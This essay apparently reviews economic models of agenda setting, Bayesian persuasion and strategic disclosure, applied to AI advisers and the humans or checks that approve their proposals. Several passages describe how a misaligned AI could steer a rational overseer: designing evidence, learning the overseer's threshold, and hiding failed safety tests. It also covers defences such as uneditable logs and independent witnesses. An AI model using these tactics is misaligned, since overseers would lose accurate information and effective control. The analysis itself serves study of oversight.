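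The best evidence about defaults comes from a change in Oregon law. From 1987 to 1990, the state gave districts a "safety net" that set the default at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared this period with the earlier one, when defaults were often zero or very low, and found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Other things may have changed in Oregon at the same time, but comparing periods before and after a rule change is more convincing than comparing districts that may always have differed in other ways.

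### Formal and real authority

Romer and Rosenthal's voters know what they are voting on, but *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers a person in charge who may not know what they are approving. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may depend on the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions suggest.

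In their model, an agent looks for a project on behalf of a principal. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that an ignorant principal would rather do nothing than choose at random. Doing nothing is worth 0 to her. Her favourite project is worth *B*, and the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, called *congruence*, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder, at a cost. Before that cost, the principal's expected payoff is

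*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *αB*.

The first term covers the cases in which the principal is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers those in which only the agent is informed, so he proposes his favourite and she approves it. She approves because *αB* is greater than 0, which means that his favourite is, on average, better for her than nothing. An *α* of 0.05 would be enough for her to approve.

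Suppose the principal is informed 20% of the time and the agent 80% of the time. The principal chooses the project in 20% of cases, the agent effectively chooses it in 64%, and nothing happens in the remaining 16%. The agent has most of the real authority even though the principal can always overrule him.

Aghion and Tirole note an exception. If one of the serious candidates would harm the principal, and the agent can prove what each project is worth, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules out the harmful project. Her formal authority then gets her some information, although the agent still chooses among the remaining projects.

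Their principal is also stronger than a gatekeeper, because once informed she can substitute her own project, whereas a gatekeeper can only refuse. In the basic model with provable information, the agent's favourite is always at least acceptable to the gatekeeper, so she would approve it whether or not she had investigated. Investigating is worthwhile for her only if it might reveal something she would refuse. With *B* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and the probabilities above, the principal expects 0.52 and a gatekeeper in her place only 0.40.

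A more capable agent gives the principal less reason to check. Becoming informed is worth (1 − *αe*) × *B* to her, where *e* is the agent's chance of being informed. If *α* is 0.5 and *e* rises from 40% to 80%, the value of her own research drops from 0.8*B* to 0.6*B*. She can then reasonably look less closely, which leaves more decisions to him. Overwork has a similar effect, since a principal with too many decisions to make has less time for each.

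*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies this model to an organisation that can give the final decision to either an employee or an AI. When the employee has the final decision but has learned nothing, he accepts the AI's recommendation. He also puts in less effort if the AI is better, since he can rely on it more often. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

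Their simplest example shows how quickly real authority can shift to the AI as it becomes better informed. If the AI learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the employee learns it with probability 1 − *βE*, where *β* is the congruence between the AI's choice and the employee's interests. The employee always has the last word, but the AI's recommendation decides the outcome when the AI is informed and the employee is not, which happens with probability *βE*². If *β* is 0.8, an AI that is informed half the time decides 20% of cases, and one that is informed 90% of the time decides 65%.

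This result is theoretical and assumes that the AI generally recommends what the organisation wants. The main harm from the employee's reduced effort is then that nobody has an answer when the AI has none. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation may even prefer a less reliable AI, to keep its employees working. If the AI had goals of its own, the same drop in effort would help it achieve them. Athey and colleagues also consider a biased AI whose recommendations are worse for both the organisation and the employee. The employee responds by working harder, but only because he knows about the bias.

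### How far a good default protects the gatekeeper

An owner who worries about the proposer should improve the default, which answers much of this argument. When the options lie on a line, the range of proposals the gatekeeper would accept shrinks to nothing as the default approaches the gatekeeper's ideal. Oregon's safety net improved the default in roughly this way, and it seems to have worked. Kiewiet and McCubbins interpret the stopgap rule in Congress similarly, as insurance against extortion by the committee that writes the spending bills.

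Kiewiet and McCubbins add that the threat of a terrible default may not be credible, because the proposer would suffer from it too. On the line, a default of 0 is much further from the proposer's ideal than from the gatekeeper's, so a gatekeeper that expected a second offer might refuse the first. The Oregon boards, however, conceded little after a defeat. In Ladha and colleagues' sample, 42 districts lost their first vote. Of these, 16 put the same figure to the voters again and three asked for more. The average proposal across the 42 fell by only about 1%, and every district eventually passed a budget.

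A good default can also become a bad one. If the default stays at 0.3 while the gatekeeper's ideal rises to 0.45, the proposer can get 0.6 again. Oregon set its safety net in dollars, so inflation would have eroded its value. A default that is too high causes the opposite problem. In the last row of the table, the proposer blocks a cut by submitting nothing. Under a safety net, voters who think last year's budget was too large may be unable to reduce it.

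The owner often cannot choose the default, as with the department's empty post. An owner who could get close to the ideal without a proposer would also have little reason to employ one, so good defaults are probably easiest to arrange where a proposer has least to offer.

The reply also depends on the gatekeeper comparing each submission with the default, which a program may not do. A verifier that accepts any budget up to 0.8 will accept 0.8 even if the default is 0.3, the owner's ideal. The attacker in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* could raise costs despite a good default because the safety check tested whether a draft was feasible, not whether it was better than what the trusted solver would have done.

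## The case that choosing the evidence steers even a rational gatekeeper

A proposer often chooses both what to submit and what anyone will learn about it. A search committee picks the referees, a drug company designs the trial, and a prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question. A gatekeeper who knows this can correct for it, as the director could when her committee forwarded only the best of three letters. But a committee that expects this correction can gather evidence in a way that leaves her just willing to appoint the candidate, even after she allows for the committee's motives. Economists call choosing what others will learn *information design*, or *Bayesian persuasion* when the audience applies Bayes's rule correctly.

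### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge has to convict or acquit. She wants the correct verdict and counts both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with a 30% prior probability of guilt. The prosecutor decides how to investigate and must by law report the result honestly.

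Without an investigation the judge always acquits. With one that uncovers the whole truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that is deliberately less accurate. It flags every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, it therefore flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A flag means that guilt is exactly 50% likely, and the judge convicts. (As in the agenda-setting model, an indifferent gatekeeper says yes.)

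| Investigation | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Conviction rate | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| Flags everybody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. She makes no error in reasoning. When the investigation flags a defendant, convicting is as good a decision as she can make.

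The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. The judge is right 70% of the time with this evidence, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without looking at it. She does no better because the evidence never gives her a reason to prefer convicting. When the investigation clears a defendant, she acquits, as she would have done anyway. When it flags one, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The gatekeeper on the line was also indifferent when it accepted a budget of 0.6.

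Her mistakes do change in kind. Without evidence she frees 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent ones. Most people would think the second much worse, and a judge who agreed with them would demand more than 50%. Let *p* be the prior and *t* the threshold, with *p* below *t*. The highest acceptance rate that the proposer can obtain is

*p* / *t*,

because each acceptance has to carry a probability of at least *t*, and the prior supplies only *p* in total. At a threshold of 50% this gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. At 90% it gives 33%, and the judge convicts only about three innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. A demanding standard of proof therefore removes most of the prosecutor's advantage, although the judge is still no better off, by her own lights, than if she had acquitted everyone.

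The same formula applies to the director, whose prior was 40% and whose threshold was 60%. If a committee wanted to fill the post with anyone and could choose any method of assessment, it could get her to appoint 67 of every 100 such applicants, compared with 45 if it relied on one letter from a random referee.

We can measure the prosecutor's influence by changing what the prosecutor wants while keeping the same judge. A prosecutor who wants acquittals investigates nothing, and the conviction rate is 0%. One who wants correct verdicts uncovers everything, and the rate is 30%. One who wants convictions gets a rate of 60%. In all three cases, the judge is right at least 70% of the time, because a judge who understands the evidence can always ignore it and still be right that often.

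### The geometry of persuasion

Evidence cannot move a rational gatekeeper's beliefs in one direction on average. If a flag makes guilt more likely, the absence of a flag has to make it less likely, and the possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the prior. In the example,

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property *Bayes plausible*. They prove that rationality imposes no other restriction, because for any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors there is a test that produces it. Bayes's rule, turned round, gives the recipe:

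P(result | truth) = P(truth | result) × P(result) / P(truth).

The probability that an innocent defendant is flagged is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7. The prosecutor can therefore start with the beliefs they want the judge to end up with, then work back to an investigation that would produce them.

The prosecutor can find the best beliefs to induce from a graph of their payoff against the judge's probability of guilt. The payoff is 0 below a probability of 0.5 and 1 from there up. A straight line between two points on the graph, one on either side of the prior, represents a test that produces those two posteriors. The prosecutor's average payoff from the test is the line's height at the prior. The highest points that such lines can reach form the *concave closure* of the graph, which looks like a string stretched tightly over it. Here the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0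 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is the best average payoff the prosecutor can get. With more than two possible truths, the lines become planes and the prosecutor may need more than two posteriors, but the best attainable payoff is still the closure's height at the prior.

Persuasion helps the proposer only if the string lies above the graph at the prior. It doesn't help if the judge would convict anyway, or if she is certain of innocence, since no evidence can move a prior of zero. Nor does it help if the payoff's graph is a straight line or curves downwards. Suppose the judge set the length of a sentence in proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wanted the longest average sentence. The average posterior is 30% whatever the investigation, so the average sentence would also be the same, and the prosecutor would gain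 nothing by choosing the evidence.

The prosecutor can thus gain because the judge has only two verdicts. Bad news doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge was going to acquit anyway, and good news can persuade the judge to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version. If a gatekeeper with finitely many options is not exactly indifferent given her prior beliefs, and there is any evidence the proposer would want to share, the proposer can gain from designing the evidence. They add that the gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of options grows.

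In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist pays for research, and a politician who can choose any policy on a scale picks the one that looks best on the evidence. The lobbyist does best with either a study that reveals everything or no study at all, depending on how closely the lobbyist's preferences follow the facts, and a slanted study is never better than both. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if industry groups do gain from slanted studies, the intended audience may not be fully rational, or the groups may be unable to commit to honest reporting. Another possibility is that the payoffs differ from those in the example, as they could if the politician could only accept or reject a proposal.

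### What the prosecutor has to commit to

The result holds only if the prosecutor settles the investigation in advance and reports what it finds, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The prosecutor's condition is the harder one to meet, because the investigation has to clear 40 of every 100 defendants and the prosecutor would rather flag them all. If the prosecutor could change the results afterwards, the judge would expect it, ignore the flags and convict nobody.

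Institutions sometimes supply this commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals refuse to consider a clinical trial unless the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor can withhold results, provided that any result reported is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation took place. She can then treat silence as a sign of a result unfavourable to the prosecutor. Without any such arrangement, the proposer may have only unverifiable claims, which a sceptical gatekeeper can discount. The proposer never does better in these other situations than with full commitment, so 60% remains the upper limit.

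Rules that force disclosure therefore do not solve the judge's problem, because the prosecutor still chooses which questions to investigate. The rules also make the flag credible, which the prosecutor needs.

The example also gives the prosecutor control over all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that after a flag, even a little more information would make the judge better off. Suppose a witness whom the prosecutor cannot influence will also testify, and is right about guilt 60% of the time. Alone, he could never change a verdict, because his testimony would raise the probability of guilt only from 30% to 39%. But if he testified that a flagged defendant was innocent, the probability would drop from 50% to 40% and the judge would acquit. The prosecutor's best response is to flag only 20 of the 70 innocent defendants, so that a flag means a 60% chance of guilt and the judge convicts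 whatever the witness says. Having the witness available therefore lowers the conviction rate from 60% to 50% and raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 80%, even though his testimony never changes her verdict.

### Choosing the evidence and the proposal together

The prosecutor can vary only the evidence, because the charge is fixed. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) lets the proposer choose both the proposal and the evidence. The options again lie on a line, with the default at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1, but now neither side knows the gatekeeper's ideal, *θ*, because it depends on facts nobody has yet established. In a summary of the version published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Kim and colleagues give the example of an industry lobbyist who always wants less regulation and a legislator whose view depends on how much environmental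 damage deregulation would do. If the damage is bad enough, *θ* is negative, meaning the legislator would prefer to tighten the rules.

The gatekeeper's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal. It accepts a proposal *x* above 0 if the expected loss is no greater than under the default:

E[(*x* − *θ*)²] ≤ E[*θ*²].

Expanding the left-hand side gives *x*² − 2*x*E[*θ*] + E[*θ*²]. The last term cancels, and dividing by *x* leaves

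*x* ≤ 2E[*θ*].

So the gatekeeper accepts anything up to twice its expected ideal. This is the formula for a known ideal, 2*g* − *d*, with a default *d* of 0 and the expected ideal in place of *g*. The proposer can therefore raise the limit by raising the gatekeeper's expectation.

Suppose *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Its expected value is 0, so without evidence the gatekeeper refuses every proposal above the default, and a monopoly on proposals gains the proposer nothing. The proposer could commission a study that reveals only whether *θ* is above some cutoff *s*. If it is, the expected ideal rises to (1 + *s*)/2 and the gatekeeper will accept 1 + *s*. The probability that *θ* is above *s* is (1 − *s*)/2, so a lower cutoff makes approval more likely but forces the proposer to ask for less.

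If the proposer's loss is also the square of the distance from its ideal, it loses 1 when the default stays in place and *s*² when the proposal passes. Its expected loss is therefore

(1 + *s*)/2 × 1 + (1 − *s*)/2 × *s*²,

which is lowest where 3*s*² − 2*s* − 1 = 0. The relevant solution is *s* = −1/3. The proposer submits 2/3, and the gatekeeper accepts it with probability 2/3. The expected loss falls from 1 to 11/27, or about 0.41, which agrees with the general formula that Kim and colleagues give for this example. They also prove that no more elaborate study would do better.

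As in the courtroom, the gatekeeper gains nothing from the evidence. Its expected loss with the study is 1/3, the same as under the default. In half the cases in which it accepts, its true ideal is closer to 0 than to 2/3, so it would have refused if it had known the facts. If the gatekeeper instead discovers *θ* for itself, the proposer's best offer is still 2/3, but the gatekeeper accepts it only one time in three, and its expected loss drops to 5/27, or about 0.19. The proposal and the rule are the same in both cases, so the change in the source of the evidence is what doubles the rate of approval.

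Designed evidence helps the proposer here because *θ* can be negative. If the study shows that the gatekeeper would like to move the other way, the proposer offers nothing and the policy stays at 0. This limits how much bad news can hurt the proposer, while good news raises what the gatekeeper will accept. Choosing the evidence is therefore more valuable to a proposer who can also withhold proposals.

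Evidence cannot raise the proposer's average payoff if *θ* is certain to be positive. Suppose *θ* is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Without evidence the proposer gets 0.6. With full evidence it gets either 0.2 or 1, which also averages 0.6 but is riskier. The average stays the same because the outcome is proportional to the gatekeeper's belief, as with the judge who set sentences in proportion to the probability of guilt. A proposer who dislikes risk will therefore provide no evidence. Providing none is also best when *θ* can be only slightly negative; if *θ* is spread evenly between a lower bound and 1, this holds whenever the bound is −1/3 or higher. Persuasion is therefore most valuable to a proposer whose interests are far from the gatekeeper's, which is also when a gatekeeper most needs protection.

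Kim and colleagues suggest that, instead of commissioning a yes-or-no study, an interest group could seek a suitable expert's endorsement. If the legislature already leans the group's way, the group would go to a free-market think tank that backs deregulation unless the consequences would be catastrophic. If the legislature is more sceptical, it would go to a centrist think tank, whose approval is harder to get but more persuasive. Even if the experts are entirely honest, the proposer has influence because it chooses which one to ask.

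The exact numbers depend on the squared losses. A proposer that did not mind risk would set the cutoff at 0 and get its ideal policy half the time. If the gatekeeper's loss is the distance from its ideal, the rule about twice the expected ideal fails, and the proposer may want to provide evidence even when *θ* is certain to be positive. Whether the proposer sees the result before making its proposal can then also matter. With squared losses it makes no difference, because the best plan involves a single proposal above the default, which the proposer can write in advance.

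### How much a misaligned adviser can leave for the gatekeeper

The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's evidence, but she had only one question to decide. When there are many linked questions, a self-interested sender may be unable to keep the whole benefit. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies this with a misaligned AI as the sender. The truth is a string of *n* bits. The AI sees the string and sends a message, and a human then guesses every bit. The human wants to guess correctly, while the AI wants as many guesses of 1 as possible. As in the courtroom, the AI commits to a rule for choosing messages, and the human knows the rule.

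One can think of the bits as claims on an expense report, where 1 means valid. The human approves a claim if it is at least 50% likely to be valid, and the AI wants everything approved. Let *R*₀ be the number of claims that the human would expect to judge correctly without any message, and *R* the number with the AI's best scheme. (If several schemes are equally good for the AI, *R* refers to the one that is best for the human.) Yachbes and Tardos prove that

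*R* ≤ (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

In other words, the AI's evidence never removes more than half of the mistakes that the human would make without it.

The proof first shows that the more approvals the AI can secure, the lower the limit on how many claims the human can be expected to judge correctly. Each claim scores one point if the human judges it correctly and one point if the human approves it. A valid claim can score two points but an invalid one only one, so the expected total of correct judgements and approvals cannot exceed *n* plus the expected number of valid claims.

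The second step shows that the AI can always get a fair number of claims approved. It draws a decoy report at random from the same prior as the real one and shows the human both without indicating which is real. Any claim that is valid in at least one of the two reports is then at least 50% likely to be valid, so the human approves it. The AI's best scheme must do at least as well as this one, and combining the two steps gives the bound.

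Since the human can judge at least half the claims correctly without help, *R*/*R*₀ is at most 3/2. A misaligned AI can therefore make its user at most 50% more accurate, and the gain can be zero. It is always zero if the claims are independent of one another. When each is 30% likely to be valid, the AI treats each claim as the prosecutor treats a defendant, passing all the valid ones and 3/7 of the others. The human approves 60% of the claims and judges 70% of all claims correctly, the same as without the AI. An honest AI with the same knowledge would have raised this to 100%. In the model, the human is guaranteed only *R*₀, because a rational human can ignore the message.

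Links between the claims can help the human, because a message that makes one claim look better may reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six bits in which the human expects 3.1 correct guesses without the AI and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. If the AI could have persuaded the human about each bit separately, it would have obtained 5.8 guesses of 1. The links reduce that to 5, and the human gains exactly the 0.8 that the AI loses. Yachbes and Tardos also show that weak links can yield only small gains. They leave open the exact value of the best possible cap on this ratio, which lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

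This is a small model, and a human who values some claims more than others might do better or worse. But it shows that an AI's knowledge, even combined with honesty about each result, doesn't guarantee that consulting it will improve a user's decisions. Rival senders may change this. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a human who consults several AIs that are misaligned in different ways.

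### What capability adds, and where it stops

A more capable proposer can run better tests. Suppose the best test available to the prosecutor detects 80% of guilty defendants and wrongly implicates 20% of innocent ones. The prosecutor's best plan is to flag everyone who tests positive, plus a random fifth of those who test negative. A flagged defendant is again exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts 50.4% of all defendants. A perfect test would raise that to 60%. The judge is right 70% of the time in both cases, so she gains nothing from the better test.

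More detailed reports help much less. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study senders who must use a fixed set of messages, such as a loan officer who reports to a credit committee through a bank's rating grades. If the sender already has *k* messages, where *k* is at least 2, one more can raise its payoff, measured from its worst outcome, by at most 2/(*k* − 1) of the current amount. A third message could in principle triple the payoff, while an eleventh could add no more than 22%. Extra messages add nothing once there are as many as there are possible states of the world or available actions, whichever is fewer. A gatekeeper that can only accept or reject, such as a credit committee that just approves or refuses a given loan, has two actions, so the proposer gains nothing from having more than two messages.

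Steering a simple gate also takes little computing power. A proposer that wants every possible case accepted can rank the cases from least to most harmful for the gatekeeper to accept, and recommend them in that order until the gatekeeper is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. The problem gets harder when the receiver must pick one of many options, as an investor does with a financial adviser's help. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) shows that if the options are independent but not alike, calculating the adviser's best possible payoff exactly is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. But if the investor will tolerate recommendations very slightly against his interest, an efficient algorithm in the same paper gets as close to the optimum as desired by sampling possible cases, so more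 computing power would gain the adviser little.

Knowledge of the gatekeeper probably matters most, because the proposer's best evidence leaves the gatekeeper only just willing to approve. Suppose the judge privately believes that only 25% of defendants are guilty. The investigation that flags 3/7 of the innocent would raise her belief that a flagged defendant is guilty to only 44%, and she would acquit everybody. A prosecutor who knew her prior would flag a third of the innocent instead, and win convictions in 53% of cases.

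A proposer that deals with the same gatekeeper repeatedly can learn the gatekeeper's prior from its decisions. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives a method based on binary search. In each step, the proposer designs evidence that would persuade the gatekeeper only if its prior is above a certain value. The decision shows which half of the range contains the prior, and ten such steps narrow the range about a thousandfold. The proposer then uses evidence slightly stronger than its estimate calls for, in case the estimate is slightly off. A gatekeeper that notices this strategy might refuse good submissions to appear harder to persuade. The proposer therefore waits before acting on each decision, so that an impatient gatekeeper gains too little from the deception. Over many rounds, the proposer's average payoff approaches what it would have earned by knowing the prior from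 the start. The method depends on the gatekeeper caring less about the future than the proposer does, which may not be true of a permanent institution.

A gatekeeper's outside information slows the proposer's learning but doesn't prevent it. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who can only say yes or no and who also consults a source the proposer cannot see, such as a review site. The proposer learns how that source behaves by watching the gatekeeper's decisions. The guaranteed limit on the proposer's shortfall per round shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Calculating the final scheme takes exponential time, which gives an advantage to a proposer with more computing power.

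Some experimental evidence suggests that more capable language models persuade better. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), models argued for a claim to another model, which rated its support from 1 to 7. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 raised a small Llama model's rating by 1.27 points on average, compared with 0.42 when a second copy of the Llama model argued instead. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The receiver also mattered a great deal. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama model by 0.23 points and a Mistral model of similar size by 1.48. A Bayesian receiver's beliefs should not move towards the sender's claim on average, and a seven-point scale leaves much less room than a yes-or-no decision for exploiting a threshold. The experiment therefore seems to be better evidence about easily swayed receivers than about the theory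 of well-designed evidence.

If the judge does apply Bayes's rule, none of these advantages can raise the conviction rate above *p*/*t*. Even a prosecutor with perfect tests, unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the judge's beliefs gets a conviction rate of 60%. To get more, the prosecutor would have to change the judge's prior or standard of proof, or find a judge who reasons differently.

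## The case that a sceptical gatekeeper can discount what it is told

The prosecutor secured convictions in 60% of cases by committing in advance to report whatever the investigation found. A proposer that cannot make this commitment may be limited to cheap talk, which a gatekeeper who knows what the proposer wants can discount. If the proposer also has evidence it could show but doesn't, the gatekeeper can infer that the evidence is unfavourable. On this view, a proposer gains very little from being good with words or good at hiding facts.

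### Why a biased adviser can only be vague

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a biased adviser can convey by talk alone. Suppose a project needs between £0 and £1 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the bureau, not the minister, knows the amount. The minister wants to grant exactly what the project needs, while the bureau wants £50,000 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants. Unlike a gatekeeper, the minister can choose any figure.

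If the minister believed exact figures, the bureau would add £50,000 to each one. The minister would expect this and subtract £50,000, the bureau would then add more, and so on, so no exact figure is credible. But the bureau can credibly say whether the need is small, medium or large if the categories are wide enough that overstating the need would usually bring it far more money than it wants.

To find the categories, measure money in millions and call the bias *b*, so *b* is 1/20. The minister responds to each category by granting its midpoint. If the need falls exactly on the boundary between two categories, the bureau must be indifferent between them, or it would misreport needs close to the boundary. Its ideal grant is then *b* above the boundary. If the lower category has width *w* and the upper one has width *w*′, the two midpoints are *w*/2 below the boundary and *w*′/2 above it.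 Indifference therefore requires

*w*/2 + *b* = *w*′/2 − *b*, or *w*′ = *w* + 4*b*.

Each category has to be 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three categories fit if the lowest is 0.13 wide, which puts the cut points near 0.13 and 0.47. Four do not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the others would take up 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

These vague reports still reduce the minister's expected loss by 81%. The bureau's bias does not raise its average grant, which is £500,000, the same as the average need. Being disbelieved also hurts the bureau, because its expected loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to reporting exact figures honestly.

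A larger bias allows fewer categories. Two categories have widths *w* and *w* + 4*b*, which can add up to 1 only if *b* is below 1/4, so at a bias of £250,000 or more the minister learns nothing. That limit applies to a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a longer conversation between the two sides can help for biases up to 1/√8, or about £350,000.

The minister could also ignore every report, and the bureau would then have no reason to make its reports informative. Theorists therefore need a reason to expect the informative outcome. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) provide one by showing that, under certain conditions, players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour reach that outcome.

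### Talk, facts and commitment in the same courtroom

A prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of the truth is too biased to convey even vague categories. If one message made the judge more likely to convict than another, the prosecutor would send it in every case, and the judge would learn nothing from it. She therefore keeps her prior of 30% and acquits everybody.

Most economic models of communication assume either that people can say anything or that they can withhold facts but not lie, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009). Suppose the prosecutor can withhold facts but not lie, and has a file on each defendant that proves whether they are guilty. If the judge treats a missing file as a sign of innocence, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and nobody else.

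| What the prosecutor can offer | Conviction rate | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable talk | 0% | 70% |
| Verifiable facts, with a sceptical judge | 30% | 100% |
| Committed choice of test | 60% | 70% |

A sceptical judge also removes the prosecutor's influence when the facts are verifiable. If the prosecutor wanted acquittals instead, and the judge knew it, the judge would treat a missing file as a sign of guilt. The prosecutor would then produce the files of the innocent, and the conviction rate would again be 30%.

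### Why hiding evidence fails

The 30% figure depends on an argument, now known as *unravelling*, that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. The argument is easier to follow with more than two possibilities, so suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each restaurant has a certificate of its score that it can display or hide but not alter, and diners pay more if they expect a higher score.

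If no restaurant displayed its certificate, diners would expect a score of 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 would display theirs. Diners would then expect an average of 2 from the rest, so those with a 3 would display theirs too. The remaining 1s and 2s would average 1.5, so the 2s would also display theirs, and diners would treat a missing certificate as a 1.

To prove this in general, let *H* be the set of scores that restaurants hide. A diner who sees no certificate expects the average score in *H*. If *H* contained more than one score, the highest would be above this average, and a restaurant with that score would gain by displaying its certificate. So *H* can contain only one score. That score must be the lowest, because otherwise a restaurant with a lower score would gain by hiding its certificate.

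In the courtroom, the prosecutor shows the file whenever it proves guilt, to win a conviction, and so stays silent only when the defendant is innocent. The judge can infer innocence from silence without finding the hidden evidence, as long as she knows that it exists and who would want to hide it. A prosecutor who was better at hiding evidence would therefore gain nothing.

### When silence stops being informative

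In practice the gatekeeper may not know whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move their firm's share price without affecting its earnings. A silent manager may be hiding a bad forecast or may have no forecast at all.

For example, suppose a regulator approves any design that is at least 60% likely to be safe, and 80 of every 100 designs are safe. The developer runs a conclusive test on half of the safe designs and half of the unsafe ones, then shows the 40 passes and hides the 10 failures. The regulator sees 60 designs without a result, of which 40 are safe but untested, 10 are unsafe and untested, and 10 failed. She knows that the developer tests half the designs and hides failures, but each of these 60 is still 67% likely to be safe, so she approves them all. A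 log of tests that the developer could not edit would show her which designs had been tested, so she could refuse the 10 failures.

Unravelling can also fail when the proposer does not know what the audience wants. A 2018 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that a risk-averse proposer may then stay silent because disclosure is riskier.

Finally, the gatekeeper may not be sceptical enough, like the director who took the best of three letters at face value. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, cite a study of salad dressings by Alan Mathios. Before the law required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings carried them and many high-fat ones did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell after the law took effect, which would not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings. In laboratory experiments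 too, people tend to be too trusting when a sender stays silent, and senders disclose less than the theory predicts.

### What talk can still achieve

The prosecutor has one proposal and wants it approved in every case. Proposers with several options can sometimes convey more by talk alone.

Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showed in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010) that comparisons can be credible even when praise is not. Suppose the director thinks any given applicant is 40% likely to be excellent and will appoint only someone who is at least 60% likely to be. A committee that wants the post filled, and does not mind who fills it, will call any applicant excellent, so she learns nothing from its praise. But if it has two applicants, it has no reason to lie about which is better. The chance that at least one of two independent applicants is excellent is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so she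 appoints the one the committee ranks higher. With three applicants the figure is 78%. A committee that can find more applicants is therefore more persuasive, and the director benefits too. The argument fails if the committee has a favourite.

Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid found in 2020 that a proposer may gain from cheap talk even if everybody knows what it favours. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) explains the result with the same kind of payoff graph that gives the prosecutor's 60%. A committed proposer can use sloping lines on the graph, but one that merely talks can use only horizontal lines, because it would never send a message that gave it a lower payoff than another. Horizontal lines do not help the prosecutor, whose payoff is 0 at every belief below 50%, but they can help a proposer with more than one way to win.

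Suppose a department is equally likely to need a theorist or an experimentalist, and only the committee knows which. The director will appoint either one if she is at least 60% sure that the department needs that person, so without advice she appoints nobody. The committee values an experimentalist at 2, a theorist at 1 and an empty post at 0. Suppose also that the director always accepts a recommended theorist but accepts a recommended experimentalist only half the time. Both recommendations are then worth 1 to the committee on average. It has no reason to prefer either, so it is willing to make each one 60% reliable. With that reliability, the director is indifferent between appointing the recommended person and leaving the post empty, so she is willing to accept at these rates. Talk therefore raises the committee's payoff from 0 to 1. If the committee could commit to providing evidence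 that was also 60% reliable, the director could accept both recommendations every time, and the committee's average payoff would be 1.5.

Scepticism can also distort the advice of a proposer who mostly shares the gatekeeper's goals. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik studied advisers who agree with a decision-maker about which option is best but are keener than she is to see one chosen rather than none. They found that such advisers lean towards options that look good to her.

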